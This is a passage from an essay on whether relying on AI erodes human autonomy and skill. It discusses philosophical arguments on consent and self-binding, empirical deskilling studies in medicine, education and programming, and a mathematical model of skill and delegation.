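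Feinberg goes furthest in the other direction. He compares a person to a sovereign state, which has absolute authority over its territory. This authority differs from *de facto* freedom, the number and value of the options a person has. Such freedom is one good among many, and a rational person may trade some of it for money, contentment or a cause. Someone might even sell himself into slavery for ten million dollars to pay for medical research. Feinberg holds that the choice is his if he is an adult who understands what he is doing, because "there must be a right to err". Likewise, if Canada's parliament voted to join the United States and other countries used threats to stop it, they would violate Canada's sovereignty even while preserving its independence.

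Feinberg still finds reasons for courts not to enforce slavery contracts. Enforcing them would mean hunting down runaways and prosecuting anyone who helped them, which would be degrading to watch and harm many other people. In *Mill versus Paternalism*, Arneson (1980) uses a distinction similar to Feinberg's to defend Mill's ban on paternalism. Interference may give a person more choices later, but it always reduces her autonomy, because somebody else has made the decision.

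Wall distinguishes two ideas of an autonomous life. On the first, a person must keep making her own decisions about how to live. On the second, she need only have chosen her life autonomously, even if it leaves her few decisions to make. Wall adopts the first because he is interested in how autonomy makes a life go well. He sets aside autonomy as something other people must respect, which is Feinberg's concern. Feinberg would agree that the willing slave no longer lives autonomously, but would still say we had no right to stop him.

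One can therefore consistently believe that a caseworker has lost autonomy by year six and that nobody has wronged him. The dynamic view is stronger as an account of what he has lost, but it needs a further argument to show that someone should have prevented the loss despite his agreement.

### Binding a later self

People sometimes restrict their own future choices to protect their judgement. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast and told them to ignore any later order to release him, because he knew what the Sirens' singing would do to him. Both Dworkin and Feinberg think the sailors were right to obey the earlier order. Feinberg also gives the everyday example of a man who asks a friend to wake him at five and ignore what he says then.

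In these examples the later wish is plainly less voluntary than the earlier one. When both are equally voluntary, it is much harder to say which should prevail. Feinberg says that his principles seem to favour the earlier self, but that this answer needs testing against difficult cases. If his answer is right, a caseworker who knowingly chose reliance in year one would have little reason to complain in year six.

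Self-binding can also help people keep a skill. In year one the caseworkers could ask the manager to make each of them judge one file in ten without the system, and to ignore their complaints about it in year three. If she held them to it, she would be enforcing their decision rather than her own. This is probably the least paternalistic way to protect an ability, but it requires people to see the danger while they still have the ability.

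A more radical proposal is to treat the later self as another person. The legal scholar Donald Regan argued that a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet may harm another person, his self after an accident, if that later self no longer shares his attitude to risk. Similarly, one might say that the caseworker of year one harms the caseworker of year six. Ten objects that the rider's earlier and later selves share nearly all their desires, projects and promises, so punishing the reckless rider would also punish the innocent man who had made the same promises. The objection applies at least as well to a caseworker, who has lost one professional skill but still has the same children and mortgage.

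### How far reliance resembles slavery

The technology ethicist Brian Patrick Green (not the Green who reviewed oversight policies) applies Mill's example to AI in *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* (2025). He fears that people will choose their goals but depend on AI for every means of achieving them. He calls such people "enslaved masters", drawing on a reading of Hegel in which the master depends on the slave who does all the work. He says that choosing this future voluntarily would not excuse it, since we ought to stop anyone who tries to sell himself into slavery. He also says that the choice would not really be voluntary, because people would not have given informed consent.

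If people do not know what they are giving up, their ignorance is already a good reason to doubt their consent, and the comparison with slavery adds little. If they do know, the case for doubting their consent depends entirely on how good the comparison is.

The comparison with a slavery contract is weak in several places. Signing such a contract is a single act, and the person signing knows what he is about to lose. The caseworker signed nothing. He read the recommendation before the file one busy afternoon, and did it again the next day. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, borrows a distinction from the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit. A person "opts" when she confronts a big decision and takes it up as her own, and she "drifts" when inertia or circumstance carries her into a new life. Ji argues that AI can preserve the outward signs of opting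 while people drift. The box on the form and the caseworker's power to overrule the system could both be such signs.

Drifting is not always bad; as Ji notes, someone may be happy with a life she drifted into. But it weakens the excuse of consent. A caseworker who agreed to follow each of a thousand recommendations did not thereby agree to lose the ability to work without them. Warning him about deskilling on his first day might not be enough. Dworkin observes that smokers can know all the statistics and still give them too little weight, because the danger is remote and the pleasure immediate.

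The remedy for slavery contracts also does not work for lost skill. When a court refuses to enforce a slavery contract, the slave can walk away with all his abilities. The caseworker is already free to stop using the system, and no court can restore his judgement by voiding a contract. The office would have to act earlier, perhaps by making him practise when he would rather not. That is a greater interference than Mill's argument supports. As Feinberg points out, a state that refuses to recognise slavery contracts does not make it a crime to enter into one, and people remain free to live as someone's slave.

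Slavery is also total, whereas the caseworker has lost skill in one field. Dworkin would have society restrict choices that are far-reaching, potentially dangerous and irreversible, as a kind of insurance policy that rational people would take out. He thinks all three features matter. Taking up chess is fairly irreversible, because a good player finds it hard to stop, but it does not put her whole way of life at risk. For most people, relying on AI for one kind of task is more like taking up chess than like slavery. Relying on it for nearly every decision might be different, especially if it damaged the general abilities people need to judge any delegation.

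When only the user would be harmed, Mill's example of an unsafe bridge is a better guide. Mill says we may seize a man who is about to cross without knowing the danger if there is no time to warn him, but he would let the man cross once he knows. According to Arneson, Feinberg similarly accepts intervening temporarily to find out whether a harmful choice is voluntary. Deskilling takes years, so there is nearly always time to warn the user.

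Mill also gave a reason to ask people again later. He generally trusted people to judge their own interests, but in a passage of *Principles of Political Economy* that Dworkin quotes, he made an exception for someone who tries to decide irrevocably now what will be best for him in the distant future. Mill thought we should trust people's judgement when it rests on actual experience, especially present experience, and when they can reverse it if experience goes against it. A user who has relied on AI for two years and could still manage without it is in a good position to decide whether to continue. Her consent at that point deserves more weight than her consent on the first day, or any she might give after losing the ability to refuse.

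### When someone else consents

So far the person who agreed to rely on AI has also been the one who lost the ability, but often they are different people. Mill would not punish people for drunkenness alone, but he would punish a policeman who was drunk at work. Feinberg contrasts this policeman with a bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor alone every evening and goes to work fresh the next morning. Someone who lets an AI system plan all his holidays until he can no longer plan one is like the bachelor. The caseworker is like the policeman, because applicants depend on what he can do.

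The caseworker's consent is therefore not enough to excuse the loss. Even Feinberg, who would let a man sell himself into slavery, holds that a willing slave cannot give away his duties to third parties. If his owner orders him to kill someone, he is still responsible, because a person "cannot give up what was not his in the first place". By the same reasoning, a caseworker may be free to give up a skill he valued, but he can't release himself from what he owes to applicants. If he owes them a competent judgement, he has to stay competent or stop judging their files.

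The manager has an even weaker claim to have consented on anyone's behalf. Mill wrote that a person should not be free to do as he likes "in acting for another" on the pretext that the other's affairs are his own. He had fathers in mind, but a manager who lets her staff's judgement decay because the system saves money is also deciding what happens to other people's abilities.

She may answer that the caseworkers accepted the new way of working, but much would depend on their alternatives. Ten describes an air hostess who had broken her company's regulations and agreed in writing to let the manager cane her, because otherwise she would have been dismissed or lost her flying pay. A court convicted the manager of assault despite her consent. Economic pressure does not invalidate every agreement, or hardly any employment contract would be valid. Ten thinks whether it does depends on such things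 as the person's reluctance, each side's bargaining power and the alternatives. A caseworker who could have moved to an office where staff still judged files unaided has consented in a fuller sense than one who would have lost his job.

The recruits who arrive in year four never had the skill, so they could not agree to lose it. The manager could reply that they accepted the job as it was. This is a fair reply as long as they could have learned to judge claims somewhere else. If every benefits office in the country had installed a similar system by then, the recruits would have had no such option, and no single manager would have taken it away.

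The same problem arises between generations. Feinberg, who defends adults' right to close off their own futures, holds that parents must keep as many of a child's central options open as possible until she can choose among them herself. Mill wanted every child to take a public examination each year, so that all would acquire and, more importantly, retain a minimum of general knowledge. He would have fined fathers whose children could not read. Neither argument requires parents to pass on every skill they have, since teaching one takes time from teaching another. But on both views, adults owe children the ability to choose and may not give it up on their behalf.

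Mill did not propose such examinations for adults, and he thought it dangerous to let governments exclude people from professions for lacking qualifications. But he worried about a society that leaves all its practical business to a skilled bureaucracy. The public would become "ill-qualified, for want of practical experience, to criticise or check" what the officials did. People might still rebel and put someone new in charge, but everything would go on much as before, because nobody else could do the officials' work. A generation that handed its public decisions to AI systems could leave its children in a similar position. They would have the legal power to switch the systems off, but applicants would then get no competent decision, because nobody would be able to make one.

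## Evidence on whether relying on AI weakens unaided judgement

The caseworkers' loss of judgement in the benefits office example is an assumption. Researchers who study whether this happens to real people measure several different outcomes. A caseworker might become worse at judging files when the system is off, become worse at noticing when the system is wrong, or keep both abilities but become less willing to decide alone. Any of these could happen without the others, though discussions of deskilling often treat them as one.

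Studies also differ in whether people had the skill before they started using AI. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) distinguishes people who use AI to apply an ability they already have from people whose ability is still forming. Most controlled studies have tested students and novices. Such studies can show that AI keeps someone from learning a skill, which is the danger for a recruit who joins the benefits office in year four, but not that an experienced caseworker would lose a skill he already has.

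### Doctors who use AI to find polyps

The most direct evidence about experienced professionals comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can develop into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after.

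The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 unaided colonoscopies before the introduction of AI, and in 22.4% of 648 unaided colonoscopies afterwards. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the fall remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experts who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

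The study was not randomised, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and did almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they had started highest, which could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy hardly changed.

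When the AI was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. The AI seemed to help when this rate was compared with their unaided work in the same months, but not when it was compared with their unaided work before the AI arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the benefits of AI because the doctors in the comparison groups might already have got worse through using it. An inspector who tested the benefits office only in year six could make the same mistake.

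Three months is a short time for doctors to lose a skill they have practised for decades. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors used to the AI became less motivated and less focused when they worked without it, and they cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less during colonoscopy with AI. In a letter about the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a more favourable interpretation, which they call skill reallocation. Doctors may spend less effort on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They argue that this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. In a reply to this and other letters, Budzyń and two co-authors described their work as hypothesis-generating.

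A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of patients in the three phases. AI helped less experienced doctors while they used it, raising their rate from 31.9% to 39.5%. Their rate was 36.3% after they stopped, but after adjustment for differences between patients, this was not clearly better than before they had AI.

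Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The Polish result could therefore reflect a lapse that disappears once doctors stop using AI. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it much. Some of the less experienced doctors did very few colonoscopies in the last phase, and the trial could have missed a modest loss or gain.

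The timing explanation fits a third study less well. Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms for three years. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline, even though the centre kept using AI in the other rooms. The *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that there were 53 doctors, and that those who had detected many adenomas before AI arrived kept improving without it, while the others stayed about the same. However, doctors may improve over three years for unrelated reasons, which could hide a loss of skill from using AI.

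*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. On balance, routine use of AI may sometimes lower experts' unaided performance, but nobody has shown that it generally does.

Even if the Polish result is right, it is evidence about performance more than about autonomy. A doctor who misses more adenomas still runs her own examination and decides what to do about the growths she finds. The loss matters more for effective revocability, because a hospital that switched off its AI would return patients to doctors who were, at least for a while, worse at finding adenomas than they used to be. Guidelines recommend finding adenomas in at least 25% of colonoscopies. The Polish doctors' unaided rate fell from above this minimum to below it, although the rate also depends on which patients they saw.

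### Pilots and drivers

Studies of older technologies give some idea of the longer-term effects. In *The enrichment paradox*, Park, Kim and Han (2026) summarise research on pilots and satellite navigation and fit a mathematical model of skill loss to the results. In simulator tests by Casner and Schooler, 38% of airline pilots who had long flown with autopilot failed basic tasks of situational awareness, meaning they lost track of what was happening with the flight. Their manual flying skills held up well, although Bainbridge had expected physical skills to deteriorate.

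This result bears directly on the standard example of the decide-to-delegate model, a pilot who can switch off the autopilot. Manual flying skill is little use to a pilot who takes back control without knowing what the aircraft is doing. But the tests measured the pilots only after years of flying with automation. Park and colleagues treat the 38% failure rate as a 38% decline in ability, which assumes that nearly all the pilots could once do the tasks. Even if they could, the failure rate does not measure how much skill they lost, because a pilot who narrowly fails a test still has some of the skill.

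Dahmani and Bohbot followed people for three years and found that those who used satellite navigation more tended to show a greater decline in spatial memory. The correlation was strong, at −0.68, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship. It does not by itself show that the devices caused the decline, since people whose memory was getting worse might have used them more. A driver who needs a device to find her way across town may also still govern her life as much as before, since she chooses where to go and can usually tell whether she has arrived.

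### Students who practise with AI

Experiments in schools provide stronger evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can assign students at random. In an experiment by Bastani and colleagues, which Fan describes, about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with the AI model GPT-4, with a modified version of it, or without AI. Students with ordinary GPT-4 scored 48% higher than those without AI on the practice problems, but 17% lower on a later exam that everyone took unaided.

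Students who used the modified version, which gave hints instead of solutions, did 127% better in practice, and their exam scores showed no statistically detectable deficit. This does not prove that hints do no harm, but both versions used the same underlying model, so the harm did not come from AI as such. The experiment covered a single semester and tested material the students were still learning, so it shows that easy answers can stop people from acquiring a skill.

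The effect can last longer than a lesson. Fan also describes an experiment by Barcaui in which 120 students studied either with unrestricted use of a chatbot or in the traditional way. In a surprise test 45 days later, the chatbot group scored 11 percentage points lower.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, studied 3.2 million learning interactions over ten years on ALEKS, a widely used online mathematics platform. They compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require her to manipulate a diagram on the screen. If AI was changing how students worked, the time spent on the two types should have diverged after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In the eleven quarters after the release, the time college students spent learning from word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. Fifth-graders,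 who have less independent access to AI, showed no detectable change.

Students also learned less. In supervised tests, the odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same period. A fall of this size would lower a 70% success rate to about 64%. In unsupervised tests the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students could use AI there. It is hard to think of a change in teaching or in the students that would push the two results in opposite directions.

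The estimate for supervised tests is based on only 6,698 answers, and its margin of error ranges from almost no fall to a 44% fall. Rismanchian and colleagues also could not tell which students had used AI. The students in 2025 were different people from those in 2020, so the study suggests that newer students learned less, but it does not show that any student got worse.

Weaker algebra may reduce the number of calculations a student can later check herself, and so make her less able to judge when to trust a machine with them. It does not make her less autonomous in general.

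### Programmers and writers

Professionals learning something new seem to face the same problem as students. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 52 software developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a programming library they did not know. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to a summary by Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks, partly because some participants spent a long time writing questions to the assistant.

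The developers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them, and Shen and Tamkin credit this for much of what those developers learned. However, the sample was small, and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so developers who knew little about the library then might still have learned it over the following month. Longer-term evidence on programmers is harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) finds that cohorts of competitive programmers practise differently, in a way consistent with AI use, but its tests cannot show that AI was the cause.

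Writing experiments have tended to find that AI's benefits disappear when people work without it, rather than that it harms their unaided work. Shen and Tamkin describe a study by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance reviews, welcome emails and similar writing, but the improvement did not carry over to later tasks they did alone. In a study of 117 people that Fan reviews, ChatGPT raised essay scores but made no detectable difference to what participants learned or could apply elsewhere, though those who used it monitored their own work less.

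### When people do better afterwards

Some people perform better alone after using AI. Contractor and Reyes, whose experiment Fan summarises, gave some of 211 participants access to an AI assistant and then tested everyone under supervision without it. The group given access scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than the rest, enough to move an average participant to roughly the 61st percentile. Most of the gain remained a week later. The gain was concentrated among people who had asked the assistant to explain concepts, while those who had used it to generate text lost their gains once they no longer had access.

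The gain was much larger in an experiment by Kumar and colleagues on empathic communication, in which 968 participants improved by about one standard deviation on most measures. The AI assessed participants' own attempts and gave them guidance, rather than communicating for them. An office could use AI in the same way by having caseworkers judge a file before asking the system to criticise their reasoning.

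Medical trainees may benefit as well. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared three doctors who had learned colonoscopy with AI and three who had learned without it. In their first 1,000 unaided colonoscopies after training, the doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained doctors also spent about a minute longer on the inspection, perhaps because they had learned to look carefully from the AI's frequent alerts.

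Even with 6,000 patients, this result is less certain than it looks, because there were only three doctors in each group and no random assignment. One exceptionally careful doctor could account for much of the gap. The less experienced doctors in Norway showed no clear lasting gain, but each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before using AI and may already have formed their habits.

### Answers, hints and effort

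In most of the learning studies, people learned less when the AI did the thinking for them. But the cause is hard to identify because people often choose how to use the AI. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online participants a series of fraction problems. Some had an AI assistant that disappeared without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, these participants solved 57% of the last three, while those who had never had the assistant solved 74%.

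That gap was probably too large, because the researchers had excluded people who solved too few of the earlier problems, and weak participants with AI could pass this check by copying its answers. A second experiment, with 585 participants in the final analysis, instead screened people with a test taken before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77% but was still statistically significant. A third experiment, on reading comprehension, showed the same general pattern.

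In the second experiment, 61% of the participants with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. They solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who had asked for hints or clarification. The small group who had the AI but reported not using it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who had never been offered it. Leaving the AI unused is very unlikely to have improved their skill with fractions, so they may have been more able or more determined from the start. The groups had similar scores on the earlier test, but it had only three easy problems.

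The same doubt applies to Shen and Tamkin's study. They watched recordings of every participant and identified six ways of using the assistant. In three of them, people stayed mentally engaged, for example by asking for explanations, and average quiz scores ranged from 65% to 86%. In the other three, people handed over most of the work, and average scores ranged from 24% to 39%. The six patterns covered only 26 developers, so a few unusually good ones could change a pattern's average substantially.

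In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, participants who had asked for AI help later solved 3.42 puzzle items a minute without it, against 3.86 for those who had not asked. The study has a similar limitation, because people chose whether to ask for help, even though the cost of getting it was randomly varied. Those who used AI also did better with it than they did alone, so neither they nor an employer could have judged their skill from their AI-assisted results.

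The experiment by Bastani and colleagues is more convincing on this point because it assigned students to software that gave either answers or hints. But as Fan points out, the researchers controlled what the software offered, not how much each student thought. A student given hints can use them passively, and a student given answers can check them line by line.

More effort is not always better, either. Alsaiari and colleagues ran a semester-long trial with 329 students, in which those who received direct feedback from an AI had about three times the odds of revising their work as those who received only prompts to reflect. Novices often did not know what to do with the prompts. Someone who has never assessed a housing claim may need to see a few good answers before hints can help her.

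People often seem to use AI in the way that teaches them least. Fan discusses a set of 574,740 student conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, nearly half of which consisted of an instruction and an output with minimal engagement. Nobody has tested what those students learned. Fan concludes that the evidence does not support a claim about whole populations in either direction, because the studies that can identify causes are small and most of the large datasets contain no measure of learning.

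### Noticing when the AI is wrong

Of the three outcomes in these studies, researchers have tracked only unaided skill over months or years. The ability to notice the AI's mistakes matters at least as much for human oversight. Unaided skill helps people notice these mistakes but does not guarantee that they will, because capable people are also prone to automation bias.

The closest evidence comes from the developers' quiz, where the gap between the two groups was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding and explaining errors in code. Shen and Tamkin included these questions because people need the same skill to supervise code written by AI. But the quiz did not ask participants to catch the assistant's mistakes while they worked with it, and it measured the effect of a single session.

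Other experiments show that people miss errors when they use AI. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Budzyń and colleagues mention a study of breast cancer screening in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. If a doctor looks less carefully because she expects help, she is likely to miss some of the tumours that the AI misses. These habits weaken oversight, but they could be just as strong when someone first uses a system as after years of use.

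None of the studies above planted errors at intervals and checked whether the same people caught fewer of them over time, which would be needed to show that oversight itself makes people worse at catching errors. Green's review of oversight policies found that people often fail to correct algorithms, but it did not find that they get worse at this with continued use. The claim that "oversight degrades the overseer" is therefore plausible for people whose unaided skill declines, but largely untested as a general rule.

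This outcome is the most relevant to the decide-to-delegate model, because a person can take back a decision at the right moment only if she notices that something is wrong. Losing a little speed or accuracy when working alone would do much less damage to her power to choose.

### Willingness to decide alone

Liu and colleagues let participants skip any problem, and treated skipping as a sign of giving up. In the first experiment, people who had lost access to the AI skipped 20% of the final problems, against 11% for people who had never had it. In the second, the difference was smaller, 10% against 7%, and could have been due to chance. The difference was clearer for those who had used the AI to get answers, who skipped 13%.

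These participants had used AI for only 10 to 15 minutes. Their pay did not depend on solving the problems, and the assistant was removed without explanation, so some may have skipped problems simply because they were annoyed. Skipping a fraction problem is also different from refusing to make a decision that matters. A caseworker may be bored by arithmetic and still insist on judging a family's claim himself. The experiments show that easy answers can reduce persistence for a few minutes. The paper only raises the possibility that the effect builds up over years.

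Surveys suggest that confidence may fall too. Shen and Tamkin cite one in which knowledge workers reported less mental effort and less confidence when they used generative AI. But such surveys record people's impressions at one time and cannot show what caused them. A direct test would have people choose repeatedly between deciding alone and following the AI, and compare those choices with how well they decide alone. If someone hands over more decisions while her skill stays the same, she has lost justified confidence and, with it, some of her practical freedom to choose.

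### Conversations with Claude

Most of these experiments measure performance. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) come much closer to measuring autonomy. They used an automated, privacy-protecting tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for ones that might lead a user to form false beliefs, make value judgements that were not really her own, or act in ways that did not fit her values. They call this "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user went on to believe or do.

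Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Rates were higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health. Some users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and appeared to send the AI's words unchanged. Others called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. A few users later expressed regrets such as "it wasn't me" about messages Claude had drafted.

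None of this requires a loss of skill. Someone who sends a message that misstates her feelings may be able to write a better one. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, make their own value judgements or act on their values. Their example of a loss that does not disempower is a person who can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation. The caseworker who can no longer tell a strong claim from a weak one seems to meet the condition for disempowerment in his job, but most drivers with satellite navigation probably do not.

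In feedback that users submitted between late 2024 and late 2025, the share of conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared to rise. Sharma and colleagues do not know why, and the people who send feedback may have changed. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which makes approval a poor test of whether an AI respects people's autonomy. A defender of the static view could answer that some adults like to defer and are entitled to. The researchers accept that deference is not always a problem and that their result might reflect a lasting wish to defer.

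The study had no comparison group. People also ask friends, priests and advice columnists what to do, and some follow the advice word for word. The researchers also could not follow users from one conversation to the next, so they could not tell whether a user who asked Claude to script her messages would have written them herself a year earlier.

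## Whether lost ability can be recovered: mathematical models of reliance

No long-term study has tested the delegation feedback loop, so we do not yet know whether someone caught in it could get out. Mathematical models cannot answer this either, but they let us work out what would happen if people learned, forgot and delegated in particular ways, and see more easily which conclusions depend on which assumptions.

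### Two equations for skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi model a person who faces a long run of similar tasks, does some of them herself and hands the rest to an AI system. Her skill, θ (theta), measures how well she does unaided, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect. The share of tasks she delegates is p, also between 0 and 1. The AI's skill, θa, is on the same scale as hers and stays fixed. So does the decay strength Δ (delta), which sets how fast disuse erodes skill compared with how fast practice builds it, and the adaptation speed κ (kappa), which sets how quickly she changes her habits. Skill and delegation then change over time as follows:

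dθ/dt = θ(1 − θ) [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

dp/dt = κp(1 − p) [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θa)²]

The left side of each equation is a rate of change. The square brackets in the first equation contain a practice term and a disuse term. The practice term, (1 − p)(1 − θ), multiplies the share of tasks she does herself by how much she still has to learn. The disuse term, Δpθ, multiplies the decay strength by the share of tasks she delegates and the skill she has to lose. Her skill rises when the practice term is larger and falls when the disuse term is larger. The factor θ(1 − θ) keeps skill between 0 and 1 by slowing all change as skill approaches either limit. Huang and Vishnoi describe this factor as a modelling choice, not a finding about how people learn.

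In the second equation, (1 − θ)² is a penalty for how far her own work falls short of perfect, and (1 − θa)² is the same penalty for the AI's work. She delegates more when her penalty is larger, because the AI is doing better, and less when it is smaller. She considers only results and places no value on keeping the skill. The factor p(1 − p) keeps the share between 0 and 1.

Suppose a caseworker has a skill of 0.8 and follows the system in 10% of cases, and Δ is 2. His practice term is 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and his disuse term is 2 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.16, so he is still improving slightly. But the system's skill is 0.9, which is higher than his, so he follows it more often. Once he follows it in more than about 11% of cases, disuse outweighs practice and his skill starts to fall.

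### A fixed share of delegation

In the first case, the office fixes p, for example by sending a random 30% of files to the system and the rest to caseworkers. Skill settles at (1 − p)/(1 − p + Δp), where gains from practice equal losses from disuse. With Δ = 2 and p = 0.3, this is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. Delegating 10% of files would leave caseworkers at about 0.82, and delegating half would leave them at about 0.33.

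Any starting skill above zero leads to the same final level of 0.54, so a novice improves and an expert declines. If the office later cut the share from 30% to 10%, both would rise to 0.82. A fixed share can therefore greatly reduce skill, but changing the share reverses the loss over time.

### When reliance follows results

If the caseworker adjusts p himself, the model has two stable outcomes, meaning that it returns to them after small disturbances. In one he has full skill and delegates nothing, and in the other he has no skill and delegates everything. Zero skill is partly a simplification, since in the general version of the model disuse lowers skill to a default level that need not be zero.

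A third resting point, called a saddle, lies between these two outcomes. It is stable in one direction and unstable in another. At the saddle, the person is exactly as good as the AI, so she has no reason to change how much she delegates. The share she delegates, p = (1 − θa)/(1 − θa + Δθa), also keeps her skill constant. With Δ = 2, the saddle is at θ = 0.5 and p = 1/3 for an AI skill of 0.5, and at θ = 0.9 and p ≈ 0.05 for an AI skill of 0.9.

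A boundary line runs through the saddle and separates the starting points that lead to full skill from those that lead to none. Huang and Vishnoi prove that this line never slopes downwards, so a more skilled person can delegate at least as much as a less skilled one and still end up with full skill. If two people with almost the same skill and habits start on opposite sides of the line, one will end up with full skill and the other with none. Novices are most at risk, because with little skill even modest delegation puts them on the side that leads to no skill.

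Experts can also become less skilled than the AI. Suppose the AI's skill is 0.5, and a caseworker with a skill of 0.6 follows it in 90% of cases out of habit. His own results are better, so he starts to delegate less. But with κ = 3, the value Huang and Vishnoi use in their illustrations, his skill drops below 0.5 before he has cut his delegation by one percentage point. From then on the AI does better than he does, and he has reason to delegate more.

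Adapting quickly helps someone who is better than the AI, because she stops delegating before her skill has fallen far. But it makes someone who is worse than the AI more likely to lose her skill, because she hands over tasks before she has had time to learn from them.

### Why better AI can cost more skill

The caseworker from earlier has a skill of 0.8 and delegates 10% of his files. If the AI's skill is 0.5, he gradually stops using it and ends with full skill. If the AI's skill is 0.9, he ends with none. In the second case, even a caseworker with a skill of 0.9 would end with none if he started by delegating more than about 5% of his files. The limit is no higher for a caseworker with a skill of 0.8, so 10% is too much.

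Huang and Vishnoi prove in general that raising the AI's skill never moves the boundary up, and that for any starting point short of the extremes, a good enough AI will put the person on the losing side. A better AI is more attractive to delegate to, and people have to be more skilled before they do well enough on their own to have a reason to stop delegating. If the AI keeps improving, someone who was safe in year one could be on the losing side in year three simply because the boundary moved.

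Early gains can hide an eventual loss of skill. In one of Huang and Vishnoi's examples, a learner starts with a skill of 0.4 and delegates 30% of her tasks to an AI with a skill of 0.5, with Δ = 2 and κ = 3. Her penalty at the start is about 0.33, compared with 0.36 for an identical learner without AI, so the AI helps at first. Solving the equations shows that this lead lasts only about a quarter of a unit of time. Her own skill keeps rising for much longer. It peaks at about 0.43, when the learner without AI has reached 0.61, and then falls towards zero.

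The combined results of this learner and her AI never fall below their starting level, so a manager would see no warning in her past record. A better AI also delays the point at which she would have done better without it. Learning without AI, she would overtake an AI with a skill of 0.5 after 0.74 units of time, and one with a skill of 0.9 after about 10.9.

The later loss in performance depends on the model's assumption that anyone who practises without AI eventually becomes perfect, and so overtakes any imperfect AI. Many people stop improving well before that. If caseworkers' skill never rose above 0.85 and the system's skill was 0.9, those who used the system would keep getting better results than those who did not. They would still lose the ability to judge a file unaided, but the office's results would not reveal the loss.

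Huang and Vishnoi also relax some other assumptions. If people learn something from reading the AI's answers, the low outcome rises above zero. For example, if the pull towards the AI's level is half as strong as decay, someone who delegates everything to an AI with a skill of 0.9 keeps a skill of 0.3. If good results depend partly on the user's ability to guide the AI, the boundary rises for less skilled people, who get less out of the AI, but can fall for more skilled ones. Both variants still have two stable outcomes.

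### Moving the boundary

An intervention works in this model if it moves the boundary so that more people end up with full skill. Huang and Vishnoi try three interventions, the most general of which adds a penalty, λ (lambda), to each delegated task. The penalty could represent friction that an employer adds or the person's own wish to keep her skill. With an AI skill of 0.9 and Δ = 2, a penalty of 0.15 makes her treat the AI as if its skill were 0.6, and the share of delegation at the saddle rises from about 5% to 25%.

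Another intervention makes people cut their reliance more sharply whenever the AI does worse than they do. This enlarges the high-skill region, but it can help only people who are still better than the AI, since the others never see it do worse than they do. It would therefore help fewer people as AI systems improve.

The last penalises AI-written work that an assessor detects. When the AI's skill is 0.9, detected work counts as ten times worse than it is. This penalty may suit a teacher marking homework, but an office that has installed a system cannot reasonably punish its staff for using it.

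### The enrichment paradox

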